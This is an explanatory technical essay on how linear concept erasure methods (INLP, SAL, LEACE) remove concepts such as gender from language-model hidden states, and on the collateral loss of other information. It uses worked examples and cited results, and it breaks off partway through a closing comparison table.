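# Collateral damage from linear concept erasure in language models

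## What linear erasure does and what counts as collateral damage

Linear concept erasure removes a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the internal vectors of a language model. Researchers find the directions along which the vectors vary with that information and delete them, usually with a matrix multiplication and without retraining the model. They do this to make models fairer, or to find out what information a model relies on by seeing what it does worse without it. The same directions often carry other information too, and collateral damage is whatever the model unintentionally loses when they are deleted.

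*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the aim of erasing gender stereotypes with two prompts, "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because". A pronoun is a likely next word in both. Nothing in the first prompt indicates the salesperson's gender, so any lean towards "he" or "she" comes from association. In the second, "king" makes "he" the right pronoun. The erasure should therefore even out the probabilities of the two pronouns after "salesperson" and leave "he" well ahead after "king". An erasure that also evens them out after "king" removes too much.

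The example depends on separating two kinds of gender information. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) call gender *factual* when it is part of a word's grammar or meaning ("she", "boy") or when another word in the text fixes it. If somebody "examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring", the pronoun shows that the examiner is female, whatever her job. *Stereotypical gender* is what a model infers from association alone, as when it follows "nurse" with "she". One word can carry both kinds. Models need factual gender to keep using the pronouns a user has given them and to answer questions such as who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

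### Hidden states, directions and projections

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, which every layer of the network rewrites. The list at a given layer is the *hidden state*. In BERT base, an older model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 numbers, so each hidden state is a point in a space with 768 axes. A concept's *concept subspace* is the one or more directions in that space along which hidden states vary with the concept. Linear erasure methods depend on the hypothesis that such subspaces exist for the concepts people care about.

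*Linear erasure* removes a concept subspace with an affine map, r(x) = Px + b, where x is the hidden state, P a matrix and b a constant vector. P is usually a projection, which flattens the space along some directions so that points differing only along them land on the same spot. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Each hidden state has two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the *target concept* z, the one to erase, which is also +1 or −1. The second number is the sum x₁ + z. That makes four equally likely cases, and two different projections erase z from them:

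| x₁ | z | Hidden state | After the perpendicular projection | After the oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both projections send the vertical direction (0, 1) to zero, so they have the same *kernel*, the set of directions that a projection sends to zero. They differ in their *range*, the set of vectors they can output. The perpendicular projection puts every point on the horizontal axis, while the oblique one puts every point on a diagonal. An *oblique projection* is one whose kernel is not perpendicular to its range. Here it moves the points less, by an average squared distance of 1 compared with 2 for the perpendicular projection, because it uses x₁ to rebuild the part of the second number that never depended on z.

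After either projection, the states with z = 1 coincide with those with z = −1, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. The usual standard in this field is the weaker one of *linear guardedness*, which requires only that no linear classifier predict the target better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the hidden state has zero covariance with the target, meaning that no coordinate tends to rise or fall linearly with it. For a concept with classes, such as male and female, this means that every class has the same average hidden state. Replacing each hidden state with its class average cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss, for the usual convex loss functions. If the averages are all equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

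In symbols, the condition is PΣ = 0, where Σ holds the covariances between the coordinates of the hidden state and the target. The kernel of P must therefore contain the columns of Σ, but the condition does not restrict the range of P. In the example, the covariances are 0 and 1, so only the vertical direction has to be removed.

Linear guardedness only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept. Two classes can have the same average and still differ in spread or shape, and the layers after an erased one are nonlinear, so they may still detect these differences. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the vectors is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

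The damage from an erasure also depends on what reads the hidden state afterwards. A *frozen readout* keeps the weights it had before the erasure, while a *refitted readout* learns new weights on the erased hidden states. Suppose that x₁ in the table records whether a sentence is in the past tense, and that a frozen readout for tense uses only the second number. Before the erasure it outputs 2, 0, 0 and −2, which is right twice and undecided twice. After the perpendicular projection it outputs 0 every time, so it can no longer distinguish tense. After the oblique projection it outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1, which is right every time. A refitted readout would work equally well after either projection, because the first number still records the tense and the new weights can use it.

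*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear readout refitted after either one makes the same predictions. This holds provided that the fit has a unique best solution and no regularization (a penalty on large weights). If the readout is regularized or frozen, the projection's range also matters. The readout is usually frozen in language models, because retraining even the last layer takes more computing power or data than most people have.

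Refitting a classifier after erasure can recover some accuracy, but it can also bring back some of the gender gap that erasure removed. In a test that Belrose and colleagues ran on short biographies, a profession classifier scored 79.3% on the original BERT vectors, 77.3% after gender was erased, and 78.1% after refitting. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, then rose to 0.158 after refitting.

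### Where the practice came from

Linear erasure goes back to word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he". They deleted this direction from words that ought to be neutral but exempted words gendered by definition, using a classifier to extend an initial list of 218 exempt words to 6,449. Schmidt had independently proposed in 2015 to remove gender from the vectors entirely. Researchers later applied erasure inside language models, where a list of exempt words is not enough. The word "doctor" has a different hidden state in every sentence, and in some sentences a pronoun establishes the doctor's gender. More recently, researchers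 have deleted directions for behaviors. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues whose title attributes refusal, when a model declines a request, to a single direction.

Work on behaviors also uses *steering*, which adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction. This differs from projection in a way that matters when comparing results, because projection sets the component along a direction to zero however large it was, while steering shifts every hidden state by the same amount and can push the component well past zero.

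Unintended losses appeared from the start. One step of the 2016 procedure made pairs such as "grandfather" and "grandmother" identical apart from gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that this removes a useful distinction, since one can grandfather a regulation but cannot grandmother one. The procedure also failed to remove all of the bias it targeted. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) report in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that Gonen and Goldberg found words with similar stereotypes still clustered together after the projection.

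### Three sources of loss

When a model does worse after an erasure, the loss can have three sources, and often more than one is at work.

Sometimes a model needs the erased concept to do its task. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noum, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A model probably can't write English without telling nouns from verbs, so a successful erasure should raise the loss a lot. Any rise caused by losing the concept itself is intended and doesn't count as collateral damage. But the random control only rules out damage that any deletion of that size would have done, so some of the rise may still be collateral damage.

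Another case is *entanglement*, where the target shares directions or components with another concept. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Removing gender from its input may make it worse at recognizing professions, because some professions are mostly male or mostly female, so the directions for gender and profession point partly the same way. In the two-number example, the tense survived because the first number held a clean copy of it. If the second number had held the only copy, every projection that erased z would have erased the tense too. Gender stereotypes and factual gender are entangled in this way in real models. Limisiewicz and colleagues designed their method to protect factual gender, but it still erased more than half of the covariance with factual gender in each layer they edited.

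The remaining source of collateral damage is an eraser that deletes more than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues compared two ways of erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT base. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, trains a classifier to find the concept, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE, deleted only 17 dimensions, and a linear classifier could no longer detect part of speech. INLP therefore removed any other information in the several hundred extra dimensions without erasing the concept any better. A badly chosen range does the same kind of harm on a smaller scale, as the perpendicular projection did to the frozen tense readout.

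*Collateral damage* is any loss of information or ability, other than the target concept, that an erasure causes. Only entanglement and excess deletion count as collateral damage. A better eraser fixes excess deletion, but entanglement limits what any eraser can do, so one has to decide which losses are tolerable.

Whether a change counts as collateral damage depends on how one defines the target. Suppose that after an erasure, a model gives "he" and "she" equal probability following "The king laughed because". That is the intended result if the target was gender as a whole, but collateral damage if the target was only stereotypical gender. Much of the confusion over whether an erasure "worked" could come from people not specifying which target they meant.

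### The steps of an erasure

1. Name the target and what must survive. A concept named in advance as one to keep is a *protected concept*. Each needs text that isolates it: Limisiewicz and colleagues used 219 professions without factual gender for the target, and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" for the protected concept. It is worth measuring the model's own associations instead of assuming them. Job statistics mark "salesperson" as a male-dominated occupation, yet Limisiewicz and Mareček found that it pulled two of their three models towards female pronouns.

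2. Choose the eraser. This means settling the kernel, the range and the place of the edit, which can be the hidden states or the weights that write to them. INLP, SAL (spectral attribute removal) and LEACE differ in kernel or range. LEACE, for instance, gets its range by *whitening* the data first, that is, rescaling and rotating it so that every direction has variance one and no two are correlated. For an erasure at several layers the order matters too. Deleting a direction at one layer changes the hidden states above it, so erasers fitted separately on the untouched model may leave some of the target in place. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit theirs one layer at a time, from the bottom up, each on hidden states that the earlier erasers have already changed.

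3. Test with controls. The test should cover the target, the protected concept and general ability separately, because one overall score mixes the sources of loss together. A random deletion of the same size gives a baseline for the harm that comes from editing the network at all. The readout in the test should also match the one in use: a refitted classifier can recover information that a frozen language model has lost for practical purposes.

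4. Set the strength. One can vary the number of directions, the number of layers, or, in softer methods, a weight that trades removal of the target against fidelity to the original vectors. More is not always better even for the target. When Limisiewicz and Mareček went from filtering the top two layers of BERT large to filtering the top four, the model lost most of its remaining factual gender, and its stereotypes came back slightly.

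## Why erasing one concept removes others that overlap with it

Suppose the target is gender and the model also encodes profession. If each concept has a single direction in hidden-state space, the angle between the two directions, measured after whitening the hidden states, determines how much profession information erasing gender must also remove.

### The loss as a function of the angle

Whitening simplifies the calculation because it gives every direction variance one and makes orthogonal directions uncorrelated. Let w be the whitened hidden state and y a score for profession, for example 1 for professors and −1 for everyone else.

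1. Find how much w reveals about profession before the erasure. In least-squares regression, the best weights for predicting y are the covariance between w and y, corrected for correlations among the features. Whitened features have no such correlations, so the weights are simply the covariance. Write it as c·v, where v is a vector of length one and c is a number. The prediction then has variance c², which is the part of the variance in y that a linear readout can explain.

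2. Erase gender. Gender covaries with w along another vector of length one, u, and linear guardedness requires the eraser to send u to zero. If θ is the angle between u and v, then v has a part along u, of length cos θ, and a part perpendicular to u, of length sin θ. The eraser deletes the part along u, so the covariance with profession shrinks from length c to length c·sin θ.

3. Refit the readout. The surviving directions still have variance one and still don't correlate, so the explained variance is again the squared length of the covariance, which is now c²·sin²θ.

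The fraction that survives is therefore sin²θ. Deleting more directions can only lower it, so sin²θ is the most that any eraser achieving linear guardedness can leave for a linear readout.

| Cosine between gender and profession | Explained variance kept | If the readout explained 60% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 31% |
| 0.95 | about 10% | 6% |

Erasing one concept's direction removes a share of another concept's explained variance equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their directions. Because the cosine is squared, mild overlap removes little of that variance, while strong overlap removes nearly all of it. Accuracy need not fall in proportion, since a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary.

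The same rule applies to a target with several directions, with cos²θ replaced by the squared length of the part of v that lies in the target's subspace. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines the overlap between two subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the average squared length of the part of one subspace's axes that lies inside the other. This overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Removing one subspace removes, on average, exactly that share of the squared length of the other's axes.

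### Why the angle has to come after whitening

Holstege and colleagues point out that two covariance directions can be perpendicular in the raw hidden states and still overlap after whitening. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, each with variance one and with a correlation of 0.7 between them. Gender covaries only with a, and profession only with b. The covariance directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, but because they overlap after whitening, deleting a can still remove information about profession.

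But a good readout for profession also uses a. Some of the variation in b has nothing to do with profession, and a shares part of that variation, so subtracting a multiple of a from b gives a cleaner signal. If profession has variance one and a covariance of 0.5 with b, the two numbers together explain 49% of the variance in profession, while b alone explains 25%. Deleting a therefore keeps 51% of the explained variance, which matches the formula for a cosine of 0.7 or −0.7.

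The raw cosine can also overstate the damage. In the earlier two-number example, the hidden state was (x₁, x₁ + z), where x₁ recorded tense and z was the target. The hidden state's covariance with z points along (0, 1), and its covariance with tense points along (1, 1). The raw cosine between these directions is 0.71, which suggests that erasing z would remove half of the tense information. But a refitted readout loses none of it, because the two directions are perpendicular after whitening.

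One can also compute the angle without whitening, because its cosine equals the correlation between the outputs of the best linear readouts for the two concepts. For gender and profession, one can fit a least-squares readout for each on the unedited hidden states, then correlate their predictions on fresh examples. In the two-number example, the best readout for tense outputs x₁ and the best readout for the target outputs z, and these outputs are uncorrelated.

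Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculate overlaps in raw space, so their figures describe how the vectors lie relative to each other. One can't convert these figures directly into the share of a concept that a readout could still recover.

### What refitting can recover

The formula assumes a refitted readout. Holstege and colleagues proved that the range of the projection then makes no difference to an unregularized fit. When two projections have the same kernel, any two hidden states that one sends to the same point differ only along that kernel, so the other also sends them to a single point. An invertible linear map therefore converts the outputs of either projection into those of the other. Any readout weights for one projection have counterparts for the other that make identical predictions, so if the loss has a unique minimum, the two fitted readouts will make the same predictions.

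In the two-number example, the perpendicular projection outputs (x₁, 0) and the oblique one outputs (x₁, x₁). A weighted sum gives x₁ in both cases, with weights of (1, 0) after the perpendicular projection and (½, ½) after the oblique one.

The same example shows why regularization breaks the equivalence. The squared length of the weights is 1 after the perpendicular projection and ½ after the oblique one, so a penalty on large weights is greater for the readout after the perpendicular projection. Holstege and colleagues varied this penalty for a classifier that recognized professors from their biographies. They compared LEACE and SAL with their own method, which has the same kernel as both and also protects a named concept. As the penalty shrank, the differences in accuracy between their method and the other two became indistinguishable from zero.

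They also ran the three erasers on biographies from 28 professions, which shows how much the range can affect a frozen readout. The original BERT classifier was 81.3% accurate. With the readout frozen, accuracy fell to 78.4% after SAL but only to 81.1% after LEACE. Refitting the readout raised accuracy to 81.5% for SAL and 81.6% for LEACE. SAL's three-point loss therefore came from its range, and the information was still available to a refitted readout.

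A language model's later layers stay frozen, so a badly chosen range can therefore add to the unavoidable loss. LEACE offers some protection because a frozen readout that was the least-squares optimum before the erasure still keeps the full sin²θ afterwards. But a language model's later layers were not trained to be least-squares readouts of profession. They are also nonlinear and can combine directions that are perpendicular where the edit takes place, so erasing one concept can affect another even when their directions are perpendicular there.

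### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap comes from the data used to fit the eraser, even when the model stores the two concepts separately. Suppose a model encodes gender along a direction g and profession along a perpendicular direction p, so that each hidden state is the gender score times g plus the profession score times p. The covariance between hidden states and gender is then g + r·p, where r is the correlation between gender and profession in the fitting data. If r is zero, the eraser deletes g alone. If 90% of the men in the data are professors and 90% of the women are not, r is 0.8 and the eraser deletes a direction that is partly profession. A refitted profession readout then explains 36% (1 − 0.8²) as much variance as it did before erasure.

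Holstege and colleagues varied this skew in real biographies. At the 90% setting, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between hidden states and profession, and SAL left 0.1%. These are raw lengths, so they don't estimate sin²θ, but they show how little of the profession signal remained for a frozen readout to use. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT to recognize the profession from these biographies, so the skew may have created some of the overlap in the model before they fitted the eraser.

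Fitting the eraser on balanced data can reduce this kind of overlap. One can sample or write examples in which gender and profession are independent, using enough of them that the two don't correlate by chance. But an eraser fitted on such data deletes g and leaves p, so it achieves linear guardedness only on balanced data. If most professors are men in the text where the model is used, a linear classifier can still predict gender from profession. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the eraser is meant to remove information that merely correlates with gender.

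Other overlap reflects a real dependence between concepts, and rebalancing can't remove it. "King" implies male, so no dataset can balance male kings with female ones. Weaker dependences are more common. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted subspaces for sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression in five language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In every model, sentiment and depression overlapped more with each other than either did with political leaning, as expected, since a sentence that expresses depression usually has a negative tone too. The researchers used 100 sentence pairs for each concept and warn that some of the variation in a fitted subspace may come from topic or wording, so the overlap they measured may not be entirely semantic.

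Dependence can also be partial. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that different types of truthfulness share some directions and that each type also has its own. After the researchers removed the directions that worked across domains, most of the remaining directions detected truth in one domain and performed at chance in the rest. Erasing one type of truthfulness should therefore damage the others without destroying them. Carefully chosen data might help isolate the directions specific to one type, but erasing the shared directions should still damage the other types.

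Finally, concepts may overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. BERT base has 768 dimensions, so if it represents more than 768 concepts linearly, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space this large usually overlap very little, and deleting one random direction removes on average 1/768, or about 0.1%, of another's squared length. By the same arithmetic, the 360 dimensions that INLP removed when it erased part of speech would remove 47% of an unrelated concept's squared length, while the 17 that LEACE removed would remove 2%. Balancing the fitting data doesn't add dimensions, so the remedy is to delete fewer of them. These estimates assume random directions, which real concept directions are not, so the actual losses could be larger or smaller.

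### Limits on other kinds of erasure

The sin²θ result covers linear erasure and linear readouts. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit for any eraser, linear or not, that removes every trace of a target A from a representation X. The erased representation can retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains when one knows A. In the two-number example, the four equally likely hidden states carry two bits. Knowing z leaves one bit of uncertainty, and both projections keep one bit of information, so they reach the limit.

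The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that none occurs with two different values of the target. The paper also cautions that some data may not allow any eraser to reach the limit. A bigger drawback for judging collateral damage is that the limit measures total information without distinguishing between concepts. Under these assumptions, erasing a balanced two-way concept such as gender needs to remove only one bit, which is little compared with everything in a hidden state, but the limit doesn't show whether information about profession will remain.

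A bound that does concern a target's neighbors comes from work on text-to-image diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, guided by a prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study how to stop such a model from drawing horses, for example, without making it worse at drawing donkeys. They measure overlap between regions instead of directions. A concept's region is the set of internal activations, at a chosen layer and denoising step, produced by all prompts whose pictures an idealized classifier labels as containing the concept. After widening every region by a small radius, they define κ as the fraction of the target region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover. κ is 0 when no other region overlaps the target's and 1 when other regions cover it completely.

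The bound is γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L. Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and γ is an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves activations on prompts for other concepts. L caps how quickly the probability of drawing a concept changes as activations move. If κ is above zero, erasing the target completely (ε = 0) must therefore shift the activations of other concepts by at least κ/L on average.

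The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The probability of drawing a concept changes smoothly with the activations, at a rate of at most L. Taking a horse prompt from certain success to a probability of ε then requires a move of at least (1 − ε)/L.
- A successful edit moves every activation in the target region by at least some minimum distance.
- Prompts for other concepts land in the overlapping part of the region with a probability of at least κ.

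Wang and colleagues found no violation of the smoothness assumption when they varied prompts in the unedited model, and they measured clear movement for six methods of erasing horses. The last assumption is harder to accept, because κ is a share of the horse region and needn't match the share of other prompts that fall there. Prompts about cars and castles rarely fall in that region, even if horses overlap heavily with donkeys. The assumption is more plausible if one averages only over close neighbors. The bound is also on movement rather than lost ability. The smoothness assumption limits how much damage a given movement can do, but it doesn't imply that movement does any damage.

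The evidence of actual damage is therefore experimental. Across thirteen erasure methods, averaged over five targets, none suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of the model's accuracy on neighboring concepts. For STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, preservation fell steadily as estimated κ rose, from 32% for castles (κ of 0.27) to 2% for dogs (κ of 0.89). But the neighbors chosen for "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that has lost the concept of a dog ought to lose those too, so much of that drop is the intended effect. The neighbors of "castle" included palaces and cathedrals, which erasing castles should leave intact. The pattern was weaker for five additional targets. The correlation between κ and preservation was negative for all four methods tested, ranging from −0.2 to −0.7, but not significant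 for any of them.

The bound doesn't carry over directly to language models. Success in the bound depends on whether a classifier finds the target in a finished picture. Linear guardedness is a property of hidden states and doesn't guarantee anything about ε. The estimates of κ also come from a type of layer that connects the prompt to the picture, which most text-only models don't have. FLUX, an image model with a different design, has no equivalent layer either, and a substitute measure gave values near 1 for unrelated concepts.

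Overlap between regions also differs from overlap between directions. Objects such as horses and castles can occupy separate regions, but a sentence has a tense, a topic and often a gender all at once, so the regions for these attributes overlap even when their directions don't. In the two-number example, every hidden state with z = 1 also belongs to the region for past tense or the region for present tense, so κ equals 1 even though erasing z does not harm a refitted tense readout.

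## Choosing an erasure method

The overlap between two concepts limits how much of one can survive the erasure of the other. A badly chosen eraser preserves much less than that limit allows. INLP, SAL and LEACE are linear methods, but they differ in how they find the directions to delete and where the hidden states end up afterwards.

### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. A classifier's null space is its kernel, the directions that have no effect on its output. The procedure has three steps:

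1. Train a linear classifier to predict the target from the hidden states. For a two-way concept such as gender, its weights form a single vector w, and its output depends only on how far a state extends along w.
2. Project every state onto the null space, which deletes the component along w. The classifier now gives every state the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states. If it still predicts the target better than a constant guess, delete its direction too, and repeat until no classifier succeeds.

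Each round removes one dimension for a concept with two values, and each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Multiple rounds are necessary because removing the direction one classifier used often leaves others that partly predict the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Before the erasure, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, it scored 49.3%, about chance. Learned directions worked better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the differences between ten pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time after all 35 rounds, so the erasure left nonlinear traces.

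### SAL

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), described in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), needs no classifier. It applies a singular value decomposition to Σ, the matrix of covariances between the hidden state and the target. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the hidden space, ranked by how strongly the hidden states covary with the target along each one. SAL deletes the top k directions with a perpendicular projection. If these include every direction with nonzero covariance, the result is linearly guarded.

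A two-way concept has only one such direction, the difference between the average states of the two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes projecting out this difference. On word vectors, one such projection guarded gender against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on a test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after gender was already linearly guarded. The paper therefore questions whether the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias.

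The data should be centered before erasure by subtracting the average vector. On GloVe vectors, Shao and colleagues found that deleting one direction left gender perfectly predictable, and that accuracy fell to 50.2% only when they deleted a second. A two-way concept shouldn't need a second direction in centered data. Without centering, the top direction can be the average that both classes share, which plausibly explains their result.

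SAL is also much faster. Fitting it to BERT vectors of biographies took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, deletes the same directions as SAL but chooses the range so as to move the hidden states as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- x − μ is the hidden state minus the average hidden state μ.
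- W whitens the result.
- Q is a perpendicular projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened states covary with the target. At this point everything else is gone.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening and returns what Q kept to the original scale.

Subtracting this from x removes the target. Since the formula only removes deviations from μ, the average hidden state stays where it was.

For a two-way target, the formula simplifies to

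r(x) = x − s · [β·(x − μ)] / (β·s)

where s is the covariance between the hidden state and the target, and β holds the weights of the best least-squares readout for the target. LEACE therefore estimates the target from the hidden state and subtracts a multiple of s in proportion to that estimate. SAL subtracts a multiple of s too, but in proportion to how far the state extends along s for any reason, including reasons that have nothing to do with the target.

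Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine map achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change than LEACE. The result holds for ordinary distance and for any other distance that comes from an inner product, such as one that weights some directions more heavily.

### The three methods on four points

We can run all three methods by hand on the earlier two-number example, in which the hidden state is (x₁, x₁ + z). Here x₁ records tense, z is the target, and the covariance between the state and z is s = (0, 1).

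SAL is the perpendicular projection from that example and sends each state to (x₁, 0).

LEACE starts from the states' covariance matrix, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying its inverse by s gives β = (−1, 1), so the readout subtracts the first number from the second, which gives z exactly. LEACE then subtracts z from the second number, leaving (x₁, x₁), the same result as the oblique projection.

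INLP does worst. The linear classifier with the widest margin (the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest points) also has weights along (−1, 1). INLP deletes that direction, and both numbers become x₁ + z/2. The four states then lie on a line at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, where a classifier can still predict z correctly for three of the four. A second round deletes that line as well, which makes all four states identical.

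| Method | State after erasure | Mean squared change | Is z erased? | Does tense survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| SAL | (x₁, 0) | 2 | Yes | Yes, for a refitted readout |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | Yes | Yes |

INLP erased the tense because its classifier predicted z better by using x₁ to cancel the part of the second number that didn't come from z. The direction that best predicts a concept isn't always the one that has to be deleted. A strong penalty on large weights would turn the classifier towards (0, 1), and INLP would then finish in one round. The amount of other information INLP removes can therefore depend on training settings unrelated to the concept.

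### The case against classifier-based removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make a broader argument against INLP in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. When the target concept is correlated with the model's task, the classifier for the target will also use task features, so deleting its direction harms performance on the task. They prove that this can happen even when the target's own features are enough for 100% accuracy and the model stores them separately from the task features.

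A classifier trained for the widest margin can use profession even when the gender score alone separates men from women perfectly. Suppose each hidden state holds a profession score and a gender score. Three men have the states (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and three women have (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3). The gender score alone separates them with a margin of 1. But the man and the woman closest to that boundary also differ in profession, so weighting both scores equally widens the margin to 1.41, the largest possible.

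INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which turns the profession score into half the difference between profession and gender. A frozen profession readout that uses this score now depends on gender, which it did not before the erasure. It classifies only two of the six people correctly, gives no answer for two, and misclassifies the other two.

Kumar and colleagues derive three kinds of damage from this:

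- *Mixing.* If the classifier uses both target and task features, the projection blends them, as in the example. Later rounds can't undo this, and removing more of the target now removes more of the task.
- *Removing only the task.* If the classifier gives no weight to the target's features, the projection damages the task features and leaves the target untouched. The theorem shows what would follow in this extreme case but not how often it occurs.
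- *Collapse.* Each round shortens the hidden states if the new classifier uses a direction that they still extend along. After enough rounds, nothing may be left.

The proofs assume a classifier trained for the widest margin and task features that separate the points closest to the boundary, but the experiments do not. The researchers used the language model RoBERTa for three real datasets and word vectors for a synthetic one. For each dataset, they trained a task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the target concept, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. A good eraser should leave such a classifier almost unaffected. They then ran INLP on data in which the task and concept labels agreed at different rates, with 50% meaning no correlation.

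In one dataset, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the task label agreed more than 50% of the time. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept and label were correlated. In the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

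Stopping the erasure as soon as accuracy began to fall didn't help either. The synthetic task was to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. At 80% agreement, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, the classifier relied on sentence length more than it had before the erasure, and changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%.

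Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifiers frozen in these tests, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect information that moved to where the classifiers couldn't use it. But accuracy also fell when Ravfogel and colleagues erased race from a tweet sentiment classifier and retrained its last layer. With no correlation between race and sentiment, accuracy went from 76% to 75%. When 70% of the positive tweets and 30% of the negative ones were in African American English, it fell from 81% to 66%. Some of this fall is intended, because race helps to predict sentiment in the skewed data. Losing that help should only lower accuracy to about 75%, so roughly nine of the fifteen points look like collateral damage.

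Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a balanced test set, where race can't help the classifier. At a skew of 80%, INLP cut accuracy from 72% to 52%, while SAL, removing two directions, left it at 72%. INLP also reduced the gap between the two groups of tweet authors in how often the classifier recognized positive tweets from 0.40 to 0.01, compared with 0.18 for SAL. However, INLP's smaller gap is not much of an advantage, because its classifier was nearly guessing, and guessing treats both groups alike. With only 5,000 labeled examples for fitting the eraser, INLP brought accuracy below 60% even without any skew, while SAL never lowered it by more than one point.

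### How much of the objection remains

SAL and LEACE avoid the part of the objection about classifiers. They use covariances instead of margins, and they remove a fixed number of directions, so they can't keep deleting until nothing is left. In the six-person example, SAL deletes a direction that weights gender seven times as heavily as profession. A frozen readout for profession is still correct for all six people after either SAL or LEACE.

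These methods also cannot remove only the task. If a straight boundary on some features separates two classes, the classes must have different averages on those features. The features therefore covary with the target, so the deleted direction has to include them.

Correlation remains a problem. In the example, profession still made up part of the deleted direction because more men than women had a positive profession score. A stronger correlation would increase profession's share, and any eraser that achieves linear guardedness on such data must also remove some profession information. Balancing the data addresses this problem, within the limits discussed earlier, but changing the algorithm doesn't.

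Some later methods still use a trained classifier. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and moves each hidden state along the network's gradient, which avoids the steady shrinking but still depends on what the network has learned to use. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on trained classifiers will fail in similar ways. This may be too pessimistic, since RLACE, which trains a projection and a classifier against each other, ended up very close to LEACE's solution when Belrose and colleagues compared them.

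Kumar and colleagues also suggest checking any eraser by training a classifier that has no reason to use the target, applying the eraser, and seeing whether the classifier starts to depend on the target. One way to measure this is to compare its accuracy with the clean classifier's on examples where the usual correlation is reversed.

### Erasing gender from biographies

All three methods have results on the same task, predicting a person's profession from a short biography after erasing gender from BERT's vectors. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over 28 professions, of the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession.

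| Eraser | Readout | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Refitted | 80.9% to 75.2% | 0.184 to 0.095 |
| INLP (Shao and colleagues) | Refitted | 80% to 69% | 0.21 to 0.06 |
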